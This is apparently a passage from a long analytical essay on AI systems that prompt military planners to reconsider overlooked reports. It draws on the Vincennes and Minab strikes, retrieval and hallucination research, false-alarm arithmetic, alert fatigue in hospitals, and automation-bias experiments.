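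The data that the captain needed was already on the ship. An assistant would only have had to compare the assumption that the aircraft was an attacking fighter with its rising altitude readings. But the large screens in front of the captain did not display altitude, and to learn whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, somebody had to compare successive numbers on a small readout. The Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, suggested that stress and an unconscious distortion of data had played a major part, and it recommended examining ways to display whether a contact was ascending or descending. An officer did call out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain acknowledged him, but a log of that exchange would have shown only that he replied, not whether he considered the possibility.

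In 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which studied training and displays. Its researchers found that experienced officers mostly recognise a situation by matching its features to a familiar pattern. When the features do not fit together, officers try to construct a story that explains them all. The researchers then built a prototype decision support system for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the fight on the captain's behalf. The prototype had displays for both matching patterns and constructing stories.

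One display showed the basis for judging a track, the Navy's term for a moving contact on the radar. For an assessment such as "threat", it listed the evidence for it, the evidence against it, and the assumptions a person would have to make to keep believing it. For Flight 655, the evidence for a threat could have included the take-off from an airfield that military jets also used and the lack of any reply to radio warnings. The evidence against it would have included the climb and the civilian code. To keep believing that the aircraft was an attacking F-14, an officer would have had to assume that the pilot was climbing during an attack and sending a false code. Each of these assumptions might be true, but they are harder to overlook when they are listed together.

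Another display showed the actions that the ship's standing plans called for as a contact came closer, such as querying it by radio and then warning it. It gave the window in which each action was due and marked those the crew had already taken. This kind of reminder avoids most of the difficulty of knowing what the crew has considered, because sending a warning leaves a record, unlike thinking about one. Planning staffs could do the same by turning an important consideration into an action. For example, they could log whether anyone has asked the salvage team if day 9 still holds.

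*Impact of Naturalistic Decision Support on Tactical Situation Awareness* (Kelly, Morrison and Hutchins, 1996) reports a test of the prototype. Eight expert Navy teams worked through simulated peacekeeping scenarios close to shore, sometimes with their existing system alone and sometimes with the prototype as well. With the prototype, they identified more of the critical contacts early in a scenario, took more defensive actions against imminent threats, and sent fewer messages to clarify what was going on. All three differences were statistically significant, which usually requires a fairly large and consistent effect when there are only eight teams. But the teams received all the displays together, so the result does not show how much the list of evidence or the reminders contributed. Crews who take more defensive actions could also act against harmless aircraft more often. The programme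 began after the Navy shot down an airliner, so the rate of such errors would need to be measured too.

The prototype's problem was also narrow. A track has a speed, an altitude, a heading and a code, and the designers could list in advance which values suggest a threat and which suggest there is none. A campaign staff's evidence, by contrast, is largely prose.

### What language models add and what they invent

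With language models, a system can run the same comparison on prose. A typical design splits incoming reports into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. In the next step, called retrieval, it uses each assumption in the plan as a search query and fetches the closest passages, perhaps twenty. The model receives the assumption and these passages, with instructions to sort the passages by whether they support the assumption, contradict it or are irrelevant. When a passage contradicts the assumption, the model extracts the figure and drafts a question that cites the passage.

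For the port, the model has to connect "a wreck fouls the eastern berth" with "4,000 tonnes a day". The salvage report doesn't mention tonnes, so a keyword search would either miss the connection or return every report that names the port. A language model is most useful for finding connections like this.

Errors in retrieval are the hardest to notice. If the salvage team gave a map reference instead of the port's name, the search may miss the passage. The model then cannot alert the planner to the problem, and the planner's screen looks the same as if there were none. A system can reduce this risk by searching by place and date as well as meaning. It can also show which collections of reports it searched, and when, so that planners can tell "nothing found" from "not searched".

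Retrieval can also fetch passages that are on the right subject but do not contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models given such passages often answered wrongly when they should have declined. Gemma, a small model from Google, gave wrong answers to about 10 percent of questions without any retrieved text, and to about 66 percent when it received insufficient text. Gemma was one of the weaker models, and models have improved since then. However, headquarters hold a great deal of text that is on the right subject but insufficient. For example, an old report on a neighbouring port would look relevant to almost any search about unloading.

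A citation makes such errors easier to catch if someone checks it. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve and cite cases. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on between 17 and 33 percent of queries, meaning that they gave a false answer or cited a source that did not support the answer. A planner can open a salvage report just as a lawyer can look up a case, but a citation looks equally reassuring whether or not the cited passage supports the claim.

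A question can do harm if it presupposes something false. For example, "Have you considered the salvage team's report that a wreck blocks the berth until day 9?" presupposes that the report exists and is described accurately. If the model has invented the date, a planner who trusts the prompt may delay an attack for no reason. False prompts also use up the planner's attention and patience.

Before displaying a prompt, ordinary code can check that the cited report exists and contains the quoted words and figures, and discard the prompt if it does not. This check would catch an invented "day 9" but not a real "day 9" that refers to a different berth. The prompt should therefore display the original sentence beside the question, so that a planner who knows the port has a chance of spotting the mistake.

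### The school at Minab

In the port example, every report reaches the headquarters and one system can search them all. The American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, shows what happens when neither is true. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the American target list still classified it as a military facility.

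People outside the Pentagon could have learned from public sources that the site was a school. Commercial satellite images show walls and entrances between the school and the base, apparently finished by 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school had a website and had been online for years. It also appeared in Iranian business listings. An analyst in the US intelligence system noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them.

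The United States has not published its own account. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described an early Pentagon finding that a "targeting error" had led to the strike. The full investigation also began in March, and officials involved in it told the Los Angeles Times that it had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to the defense secretary intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Draft defense bills in both houses of Congress would compel the report's release.

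A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had not done "everything feasible to verify" that it was aiming at a military target, and judged this to be worse than negligence, according to the Los Angeles Times. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's report is not binding. Much of what is publicly known about the American side still comes from officials who spoke anonymously, and the Pentagon's report could correct parts of it.

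On this evidence, the first step was easier, because the plan's assumption that the building was a Revolutionary Guard facility was stored in a form that software could read. The second step failed because the analyst had logged the 2019 remarks in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database, which informs targeting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that this database dates from the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual entry, and is years overdue for replacement. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. An assistant that searched only the main database could not have found the analyst's remarks, however capable its model was.

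Existing software could have detected a conflict in the imagery by comparing an old satellite picture with a new one and marking the changes. But *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a practice in which human reviewers looked over targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and requested that comparison only if they noticed something odd. A reviewer who saw only the old information had little reason to request it. The comparison is therefore least likely when the file looks consistent, which is when a check that runs without a request would be most useful.

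Albergotti's sources concluded in March that people were to blame and that AI would probably not have made this error, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have prevented it. Their view of what AI can do is reasonable, but later reporting complicates their conclusion about blame, because people were relying on AI software. Officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven, the map-based system described earlier, to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If the officials are right, some staff took the absence of a flag to mean that the intelligence had been checked.

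An estimate of what reviewers had considered could also easily have been wrong. Senator Tim Kaine complained in a letter to the defense secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst raised concerns, and he asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns (Kaine, 2026). A system that counts reviews would rate a target as thoroughly considered if people had approved it several times, but none of those approvals shows that a reviewer had seen the 2019 remarks. The system has to record whether reviewers have seen each piece of evidence, because a record for the target as a whole would have made a prompt less likely with each approval.

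The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". The article does not identify the platform as Maven. If this account is right, the simple check on dates worked, and a warning reached people who could have acted on it. The alert presumably flagged the information as old without identifying what had changed. The list had a thousand targets for the first day, and many of them may have carried the same alert.

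A specific prompt might have read: "An analyst logged changes to this site in 2019, and public listings include a school here. The target record classifies it as a military facility. Have you considered this?" The system could have shown a reviewer this question only if it had a working link to the analyst's remarks or to public sources. Nobody can know whether the prompt would have saved the school, but it would have been much harder to dismiss than a reminder about old data, because the reviewer would have had to disregard a possible school rather than just a date.

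It would also have needed a reviewer with the time to read it. According to the Los Angeles Times, Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the site. A separate check of the intelligence behind a target was optional, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it.

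Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts also want automatic checks against public maps, with a person reviewing the results. Such checks would address the problem at Minab fairly directly, because they do not require anyone to connect the old databases first. But Maven's new functions could find notes like the 2019 remarks only if Maven draws on the system that holds them.

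## When a prompt is worth the interruption

Every prompt interrupts someone for a few minutes. If staff receive too many, they may stop reading them, including important ones such as a warning about a cracked bridge pier. Designers therefore have to estimate which data is worth a planner's time and how many mistaken prompts people will tolerate.

### What a check of the bridge is worth

Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected result of the best choice a person can make with the data, minus the expected result of the best choice without it. The expected result is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Probability Management's *The Value of Information in War* credits the idea to 1966 work by Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor.

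In the river example, suppose the planner has not yet opened the engineers' report and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the northern bridge is too weak for the tanks. Driving up to a bridge that cannot carry the tanks would delay the brigade by 10 hours. The southern detour would delay it by 3 hours.

Without the report, going north loses 0.1 × 10 = 1 hour on average and going south loses 3 hours, so the planner should go north. With the report, the planner takes the detour only if the northern bridge is too weak, which loses 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 hours on average. The report therefore saves an average of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 hours, or 42 minutes. If checking it takes six minutes, the planner should check it even if the whole brigade has to wait, though usually only one officer would lose the time.

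If the bridge has a small probability *p* of being too weak, the report is worth 10*p* − 3*p* = 7*p* hours. The check takes six minutes, or 0.1 hours, so it is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.1 ÷ 7, or about 1.4 percent. The 10 percent was only a guess, but the check would still be worthwhile if the true figure were almost seven times lower.

Above 30 percent, the planner would take the detour anyway, so the report helps only if it shows that the northern bridge is usable. Its value becomes 3 × (1 − *p*) hours. The report is worth most at 30 percent, where the two routes look equally good and its value is 2.1 hours. At 90 percent it is worth 18 minutes. By this measure, even alarming data is worth nothing if it could not change the choice.

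Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2011), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, describe software that monitors incoming reports for Army units and warns the commander when something threatens the plan. They distinguish the value of information from the value of an alert, which also depends on what the commander is doing. An alert about a valuable report may do harm if the commander is busy with something more urgent. If the commander has forgotten an earlier report and is about to make a decision that depends on it, an alert may be useful even though the information is not new.

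Wilkins and colleagues did not try to calculate either value exactly. Much of what makes information valuable is known only to the people in charge, such as how the international press will report an operation, and precise results from an inaccurate model can create a false sense of security. The same objection applies to the bridge calculation, since no formula can determine what 10 hours are worth to a corps. The calculation still gives a rough estimate of how likely a problem must be to be worth checking.

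### Why most prompts will be false alarms

Signal detection theory classifies a detector's decisions by whether they were right. For a prompting assistant, a hit is a prompt about an important report that the planner has overlooked. A miss is a failure to prompt the planner about such a report. A false alarm is a prompt about a report that is unimportant or that the planner has already considered. The base rate is the share of all reports that are both important and overlooked.

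If 1,000 reports arrive in a day and the planners have missed 10 that matter, an assistant that catches 90 percent of those 10 gives 9 useful prompts. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990, it adds about 50 false alarms. The planners then receive about 59 prompts, of which roughly one in six is useful. The share is low despite the 90 percent hit rate because the other reports outnumber the missed ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

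| Reports that matter and were missed, per 1,000 | Share caught | Share of the rest wrongly flagged | Prompts | Useful prompts | Time to check them all at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 5% | about 58 | 9 (15%) | 5.9 hours |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | about 19 | 9 (48%) | 1.9 hours |
| 10 | 70% | 1% | about 17 | 7 (41%) | 1.7 hours |
| 100 | 90% | 5% | 135 | 90 (67%) | 13.5 hours |

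Reducing wrong flags from 5 percent to 1 percent makes nearly half of the prompts useful. The last row shows the same software as the first, but in a headquarters that misses ten times as many important reports, and two thirds of the prompts there are useful. A supplier's accuracy figures are therefore of little use to a headquarters that does not know its own base rate.

A designer can usually reduce false alarms by making the software require stronger evidence before it prompts, but it will then miss more of the reports that matter. The third row shows a stricter setting. If each useful prompt saved 7 hours, as a warning about a weak bridge would, the setting in the first row would be much better than the one in the third, because its two additional hits would save 14 hours and its additional false alarms would take only about 4 hours to check. With that saving, checking prompts would be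 worthwhile as long as at least about 1 in 70 was useful.

All of this assumes that the planners check every prompt. If they checked only three quarters of the prompts in the first row, they would find fewer than 7 of the important reports on average, and the stricter setting would do better. The choice of setting therefore depends on how people react to false alarms.

### What false alarms do to people

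Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two responses to a warning system: compliance, which means acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance, which means trusting the absence of a warning and so taking no precautions. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance, and misses to reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students had to track a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and press a key when the gauge left its safe range. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

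False alarms did more damage than misses. Students whose alarm often sounded for nothing took 1.69 seconds to respond when it was right, compared with 0.91 seconds for students who had no alarm. The students with false alarms apparently checked the gauge before they believed the alarm. They also did worse at the joystick task while the alarm was silent, even though it never missed a failure and they could safely have ignored the gauge. Misses reduced only reliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is obvious at once, while people may not notice a miss until later, if at all. The same would be true in a headquarters, where the planner sees every pointless prompt but may never learn about a report the assistant missed.

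The third group's alarm was right 40 times out of 72 (56 percent), which is better than any of the settings in the table with 10 important reports. This is not encouraging, but the students had to react within seconds while doing two tasks at once, whereas a planner can take a second to double-check a prompt without losing anything that matters. The experiment is therefore better evidence that false alarms spread distrust than of how much distrust a given number of them would cause among planners. Students in an earlier experiment by Meyer, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, kept responding to worthless warnings until the end, so people do not simply ignore bad warnings either.

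Relying on the software is also risky when it works well. In the first row of the table, the assistant gives no prompt for roughly 940 reports, and on average one of them is important. A planner can therefore assume that any single one of these reports is unimportant, but it would be a mistake to assume that nothing important went unread that day. Some staff may have made this mistake with Maven before the strike on Minab.

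Hospitals have the most experience with prompts that people stop reading, a problem known as alert fatigue. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software displays a warning if it might interact with the patient's other drugs, and the doctor can override the warning. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 such warnings at a Saudi hospital in 2020, of which doctors overrode 92.2 percent. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports a 98 percent override rate for 850,672 medication alerts in 2023, or more than 2,300 alerts a day. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss warnings that could have prevented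 harm.

Doctors can override a warning and still act on it, so these rates may be less bad than they look. In 33 percent of overrides at the Saudi hospital, doctors said they would monitor the patient as recommended, which was the most common reason. In another 27 percent, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If they meant it, the warning worked in most of these cases. But they may have just clicked the first plausible reason on the list, and the count doesn't show which they did. A headquarters that judged its assistant by how often planners changed the plan would have the same problem, since planners can fully answer a prompt by saying "yes, we have considered it" and leaving the plan unchanged.

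Narrow alerts can do much better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings, or 63 percent. The rate stayed between 60 and 66 percent from 2020 to 2024, so clinicians did not seem to tire of the warnings. There were also fewer than two warnings a day. Clinicians accepted only 40 percent of the warnings if the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and the remaining figures imply that they accepted about 96 percent if the patient had not. Perhaps they saw no reason to stop a drug that the patient had already tolerated. This suggests that a prompting assistant should estimate what the planner already knows, even if the estimate is rough.

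### Ways to interrupt less

The obvious remedy is to interrupt people only for the worst problems. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of an assistant called AI Consult at 15 clinics in Nairobi. A language model reads the clinician's notes during a visit. If it finds nothing wrong, a green tick appears. A moderate concern produces a yellow bell, which the clinician can ignore. A serious concern produces a red pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without. Patients' own reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups.

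This is probably the best evidence that busy professionals will use such a system. It is limited as evidence for grading, because the study compared the whole of AI Consult, which also suggests actions, with no assistant, and the clinics' staff worked hard to persuade clinicians to use it. Several of the researchers worked for the clinics or for OpenAI, which made the model. Still, the share of visits in which the assistant's first output was red fell from 45 to 35 percent during the study, apparently because clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes that caused it. That drop is hard to explain if they were just clicking the warnings away.

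An earlier version of AI Consult required clinicians to press a button, and they used it in only about 60 percent of visits. Some hospitals also show drug warnings only on request, which *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* describes as a possible way to reduce excessive alerts. On a planning staff, a button, like a chatbot, would help only planners who already suspect a problem.

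Timing mattered in Nairobi. The clinics first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to take it back. If the check ran too early, the notes were incomplete and the feedback was useless. The developers chose to run it when the clinician moved from one section of the record to another. Laboratory research supports this choice. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) reports that Iqbal and Bailey found less frustration and faster reactions when software held notifications until a break between tasks, although the best break depended partly on how relevant the notification was. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) adds that interrupting people while they wait for an AI agent to finish may disrupt them little, since they are idle. In a headquarters, natural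 pauses include the end of mission analysis, the gap between two moves of a wargame and the handover between shifts.

Prompts to a group need more care. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) points out that interrupting a shared conversation takes everyone's attention, and it treats lasting disagreement among participants about the right time to interrupt as a real difference in preferences. A prompt about one bridge should therefore go to the planner responsible for that crossing and stay off the main screen during the commander's briefing, unless the brigade is about to move.

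Holding a prompt also has a drawback, because the data loses value while it waits. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013) gives a rule for email that works here too. The software estimates when the user would have read the message anyway, and interrupts only if the loss it would prevent by alerting the user now is greater than the harm done by the interruption. Say that the brigade loses ten minutes for every hour's delay in reading the engineers' report, because less time remains to prepare the southern route, and that the planner will go through the inbox at 18:00 anyway. A prompt at 16:00 would save 20 minutes, which easily justifies a six-minute interruption, but a prompt at 17:45 would save only two and a half minutes and should wait. The constant rate of ten minutes an hour is a simplification, since the loss would jump once the tanks set off.

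Batching, or showing several prompts together, interrupts the commander once instead of several times. Horvitz and colleagues add up the values of the messages and subtract a single penalty for the interruption, which rises with the amount of information. They warn that the sum is too high if the messages concern the same thing. Five reports about one cracked pier, for example, are worth little more than one, and the software can merge them. Wilkins and colleagues merged alerts about units with the same parent unit, and also suppressed repeats about the same friendly unit for two minutes. In a simulated battle their software received more than 45,000 events and gave the battalion commander 78 alerts, of which the developers and military experts judged fewer than 10 percent to be unwanted. However, 73 of the alerts came in the last 90 minutes, or about one every 75 seconds. The experts also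 judged them afterwards, when they were not commanding a battalion, and Wilkins and colleagues had no firm data on how many unwanted alerts would make a commander switch the software off.

A limit on prompts per shift is simple to explain but seems to have the weakest evidence behind it. If software with the settings in the first row could show only 20 of its 58 prompts and picked them at random, the planners would see about 3 of the 9 useful ones. The limit helps only if the software can rank the prompts well. It also removes the most prompts on the worst days, when the enemy has hit three bridges and many reports matter at once. A more sensible version limits only the pop-ups and puts the remaining prompts in a list that planners can read during a pause.

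All of these remedies need a threshold, and there are good reasons to let the commander set it. The break-even probability in the bridge example was 1.4 percent because a failed crossing would delay the force 7 hours longer than the detour. If the enemy were close and a failed crossing meant a 24-hour delay, the difference would be 21 hours and the threshold would fall to about 0.5 percent. If the delay were only 4 hours, the difference would be 1 hour and the threshold would rise to 10 percent. Software can do this arithmetic, but the commander has to judge how much harm a delay would do. CSET similarly recommends that commanders prepare their forces to adapt software settings as conditions and their tolerance for risk change.

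Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, describe a French design that ties alerts to three to five of the commander's critical information requirements. Simple rules trigger alerts about events such as bridge damage, while people and software together handle harder questions such as a change in the enemy's posture. The staff reviews the alerts' accuracy and adjusts the thresholds. Matei and Reed give no trial results for the thresholds, but the review is a good idea because it would let a headquarters measure its own false alarms. The short list of requirements should also raise the base rate among the reports that the software examines. Prompts that start from the plan's assumptions are still needed because they can catch what the list leaves out.

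Clinicians in Nairobi started to ignore alerts when the thresholds were too low. The developers had to stop the software from showing red alerts for real gaps in a patient's history, because recording everything would have changed the clinics' work too much. A commander may similarly have to accept that the assistant will not ask about some things that matter a little.

### Hours and seconds

A check has no value if the answer arrives after the decision. At 16:00, six hours before the crossing, a six-minute check uses less than 2 percent of the time left. The same check would have used nearly all of the roughly seven minutes the crew of the USS Vincennes had. Even a prompt that takes ten seconds to read would have competed with radio calls, other contacts and a gun battle on the surface.

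False alarms also do more harm at that speed. A planner who has learned to distrust the assistant can still open the engineers' report and compare the figures. An air-defence officer who double-checks every alert, as the students did with the gauge, loses time the crew may need to defend the ship, and one who stops double-checking may fire at an airliner. For such crews, a clearer display of the kind the Navy's investigators had in mind after the Vincennes makes more sense than a prompt, because it presents the same data without requiring an answer.

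Operational staffs have more room for prompts only while they still have time to act on them. At 21:50, with the tanks lined up on the northern road, the planner's situation is closer to that of the ship's crew than to what it was six hours earlier. The assistant should then interrupt only for something that could stop the crossing, and should send the question directly to whoever can still halt the column.

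## Whether people weigh a prompt or defer to it

A planner who receives the prompt about the northern bridge in good time can still handle it badly, either by sending the whole brigade south just because the prompt appeared or by clicking "considered" without opening the engineers' report. Psychologists have studied both faults for about thirty years. Most of their experiments used systems that provide answers, so the results need some care when applied to systems that present questions.

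### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. It can lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out. If the assistant fails to connect the engineers' report with the plan, and the planner takes the lack of a warning to mean that the route is safe, the tanks will drive up to a cracked bridge. Automation bias can also lead to a commission error, in which a person follows incorrect output. For example, the software might confuse two bridges and recommend the southern detour when it isn't needed, and the planner might order it despite having the correct report open in another window.

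The best-known experiment on these errors is *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999). Students in a simple flight simulator had to stay on course and respond to changes on a set of gauges. Some had a computer that watched the gauges, announced changes and recommended responses. The gauges were always right and the computer usually was. When the computer failed to announce a change, students using it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had no computer. When the gauges contradicted the computer's recommendation, students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time.

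The students with the computer could read the gauges as well as anyone else, but many had stopped looking at them. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in a simulator for *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*. When a false message announced an engine fire that the other instruments did not confirm, the pilots shut the engine down. Some later remembered seeing other signs of a fire that had never appeared. A headquarters that asks its staff afterwards what they had considered may therefore get an unreliable account of their reasoning.

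In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two people watching the same system made omission and commission errors as often as one person alone. Training people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. This seems plausible, because training can make a person suspicious of a message on the screen, but omission errors happen when no message appears.

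Armed forces have made commission errors too. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the battery's computer classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The British inquiry listed several causes, including that the Patriot crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

A prompt leaves less room for commission errors than a recommendation, because "Have you considered this report?" does not tell the planner to do anything. A planner can still defer to it by reasoning that the software would not have asked unless something were wrong. But a prompt does not protect against omission errors, in which the planner overlooks something the software has missed, and may even encourage them. The closest evidence comes from breast screening, where software marks places on an X-ray that the reader should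 look at again. These marks are flags in the sense used here, since they leave the diagnosis to the reader. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-making in Mammography*, gave readers a set of X-rays in which the software had failed to mark many of the cancers. Readers who saw the marks missed more of the unmarked cancers than readers who worked without the software.

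### Officers, the public and language models

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to find out who is most prone to automation bias in national security. Participants had to identify which side the aircraft in pictures belonged to. After a first answer, some received advice from what they believed was a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Those who gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one showed automation bias, and those who rejected its correct advice showed the opposite, algorithm aversion.

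In an online survey that asked people to identify aircraft, those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias was strongest among those who knew a little about AI, and it levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same pattern holds in a headquarters, a staff officer who has taken a short course on chatbots could be more likely to defer to one than a colleague who has never used one. It may not hold there, because the survey's participants lost nothing if they misidentified an aircraft.

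*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The military group was better calibrated in its views of AI and less susceptible to automation bias. The paper describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and suggests that training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, can lower the risk. This is encouraging for a prompting assistant, but the experiment tested people one at a time. The paper acknowledges that some of the danger comes from other sources, such as senior leaders deciding to field a flawed system that each operator then uses as instructed. It proposes team experiments to examine this.

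Earlier work by Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, also suggests that officers are wary. In *AI and the Future of Warfare* (2023), he reported a survey experiment with officers at two American war colleges, where many future generals and admirals study. These officers did not necessarily trust AI-enabled weapons, but they could still support adopting them. This suggests that a sceptical officer may end up using the system anyway. However, Lushenko measured attitudes, so his results do not show what the same officers would do if the system displayed a wrong message.

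Training does not fully prevent people from deferring to AI advice that is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the doctors whose advice was free of errors.

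Long experience in the job offers some protection against wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists X-rays with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of the X-rays correctly and the most experienced 82 percent. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20 and 46 percent.

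### Does a question produce less deference than an answer?

In all of these experiments except the one with marked X-rays, the machine supplied an answer. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) directly compared supplying an answer with asking a question. Its 204 participants read short arguments on divisive social issues and judged whether each argument's reasons supported its conclusion. Some had no help, some received the AI system's verdict with an explanation of the flaw, and some received the same explanation rephrased as a question about whether the conclusion followed. The group given questions was the best at spotting flawed arguments.

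The result shows that a question can make people think harder about a point than a statement does, and it is often cited in favour of AI systems that ask questions. But the AI system was always right, so participants who did whatever its questions hinted at would have scored very well. The experiment therefore cannot show whether participants weighed the questions or just took the hints. Testing this would require including some misguided questions, such as one about a bridge that the engineers have already repaired.

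*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) offers better evidence that people think more when the machine doesn't give them an answer. Its participants made choices about nutrition. Those who received a recommendation with an explanation chose better than people without help, but they learned nothing they could use later. Those who received only the explanation, and had to reach their own conclusion, also chose better, and they did learn. Their learning suggests that they had processed the facts, which is most of what the principle is meant to achieve. The explanation alone resembles a prompt that gives the bridge's new weight limit and leaves the choice of route to the planner. The study by Le and colleagues described earlier, in which people saw evidence for and against each option, supports the same conclusion.

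People may not enjoy the extra work. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, compared two language-model assistants for investment decisions. One gave recommendations. The other asked users to write down their own reasoning first and then commented on it, much like a critiquing system. The commenting assistant fitted better with people's own thinking and led to slightly better investments, but the recommending assistant took less effort to use and, according to users, gave them more new ideas. A planning staff already set on the northern bridge might also need a new idea more than a comment on its existing one.

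Questions can also mislead. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 200 people watched a video of a crime. Some of them then answered a chatbot's questions about it, five of which contained false details, such as a car when the robbers had arrived on foot. The chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as a control condition without misleading questions, and 1.7 times as many as a written survey with the same misleading questions. The chatbot also confirmed people's wrong answers and elaborated on them, which a plain prompt would not do. The survey didn't do this either, but it still produced more false memories than the control condition. A planner who reads "Have you considered the damage to the southern bridge?" may come to believe that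 the bridge is damaged, even if they answer "yes" and move on.

People probably defer less to a question than to an answer, provided the question is accurate and contains the relevant fact. The evidence comes from students and members of the public working on short tasks, with no senior officer waiting for the result.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Some designers try to reduce deference by changing when people see the AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs in *To Trust or to Think*. They called the approach "cognitive forcing", a term from medicine for steps that make a doctor stop and think before settling on a diagnosis. The 199 participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates while keeping its flavour, with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. In one design, participants made their own choice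 before they saw the system's. In another they had to wait 30 seconds for its suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button.

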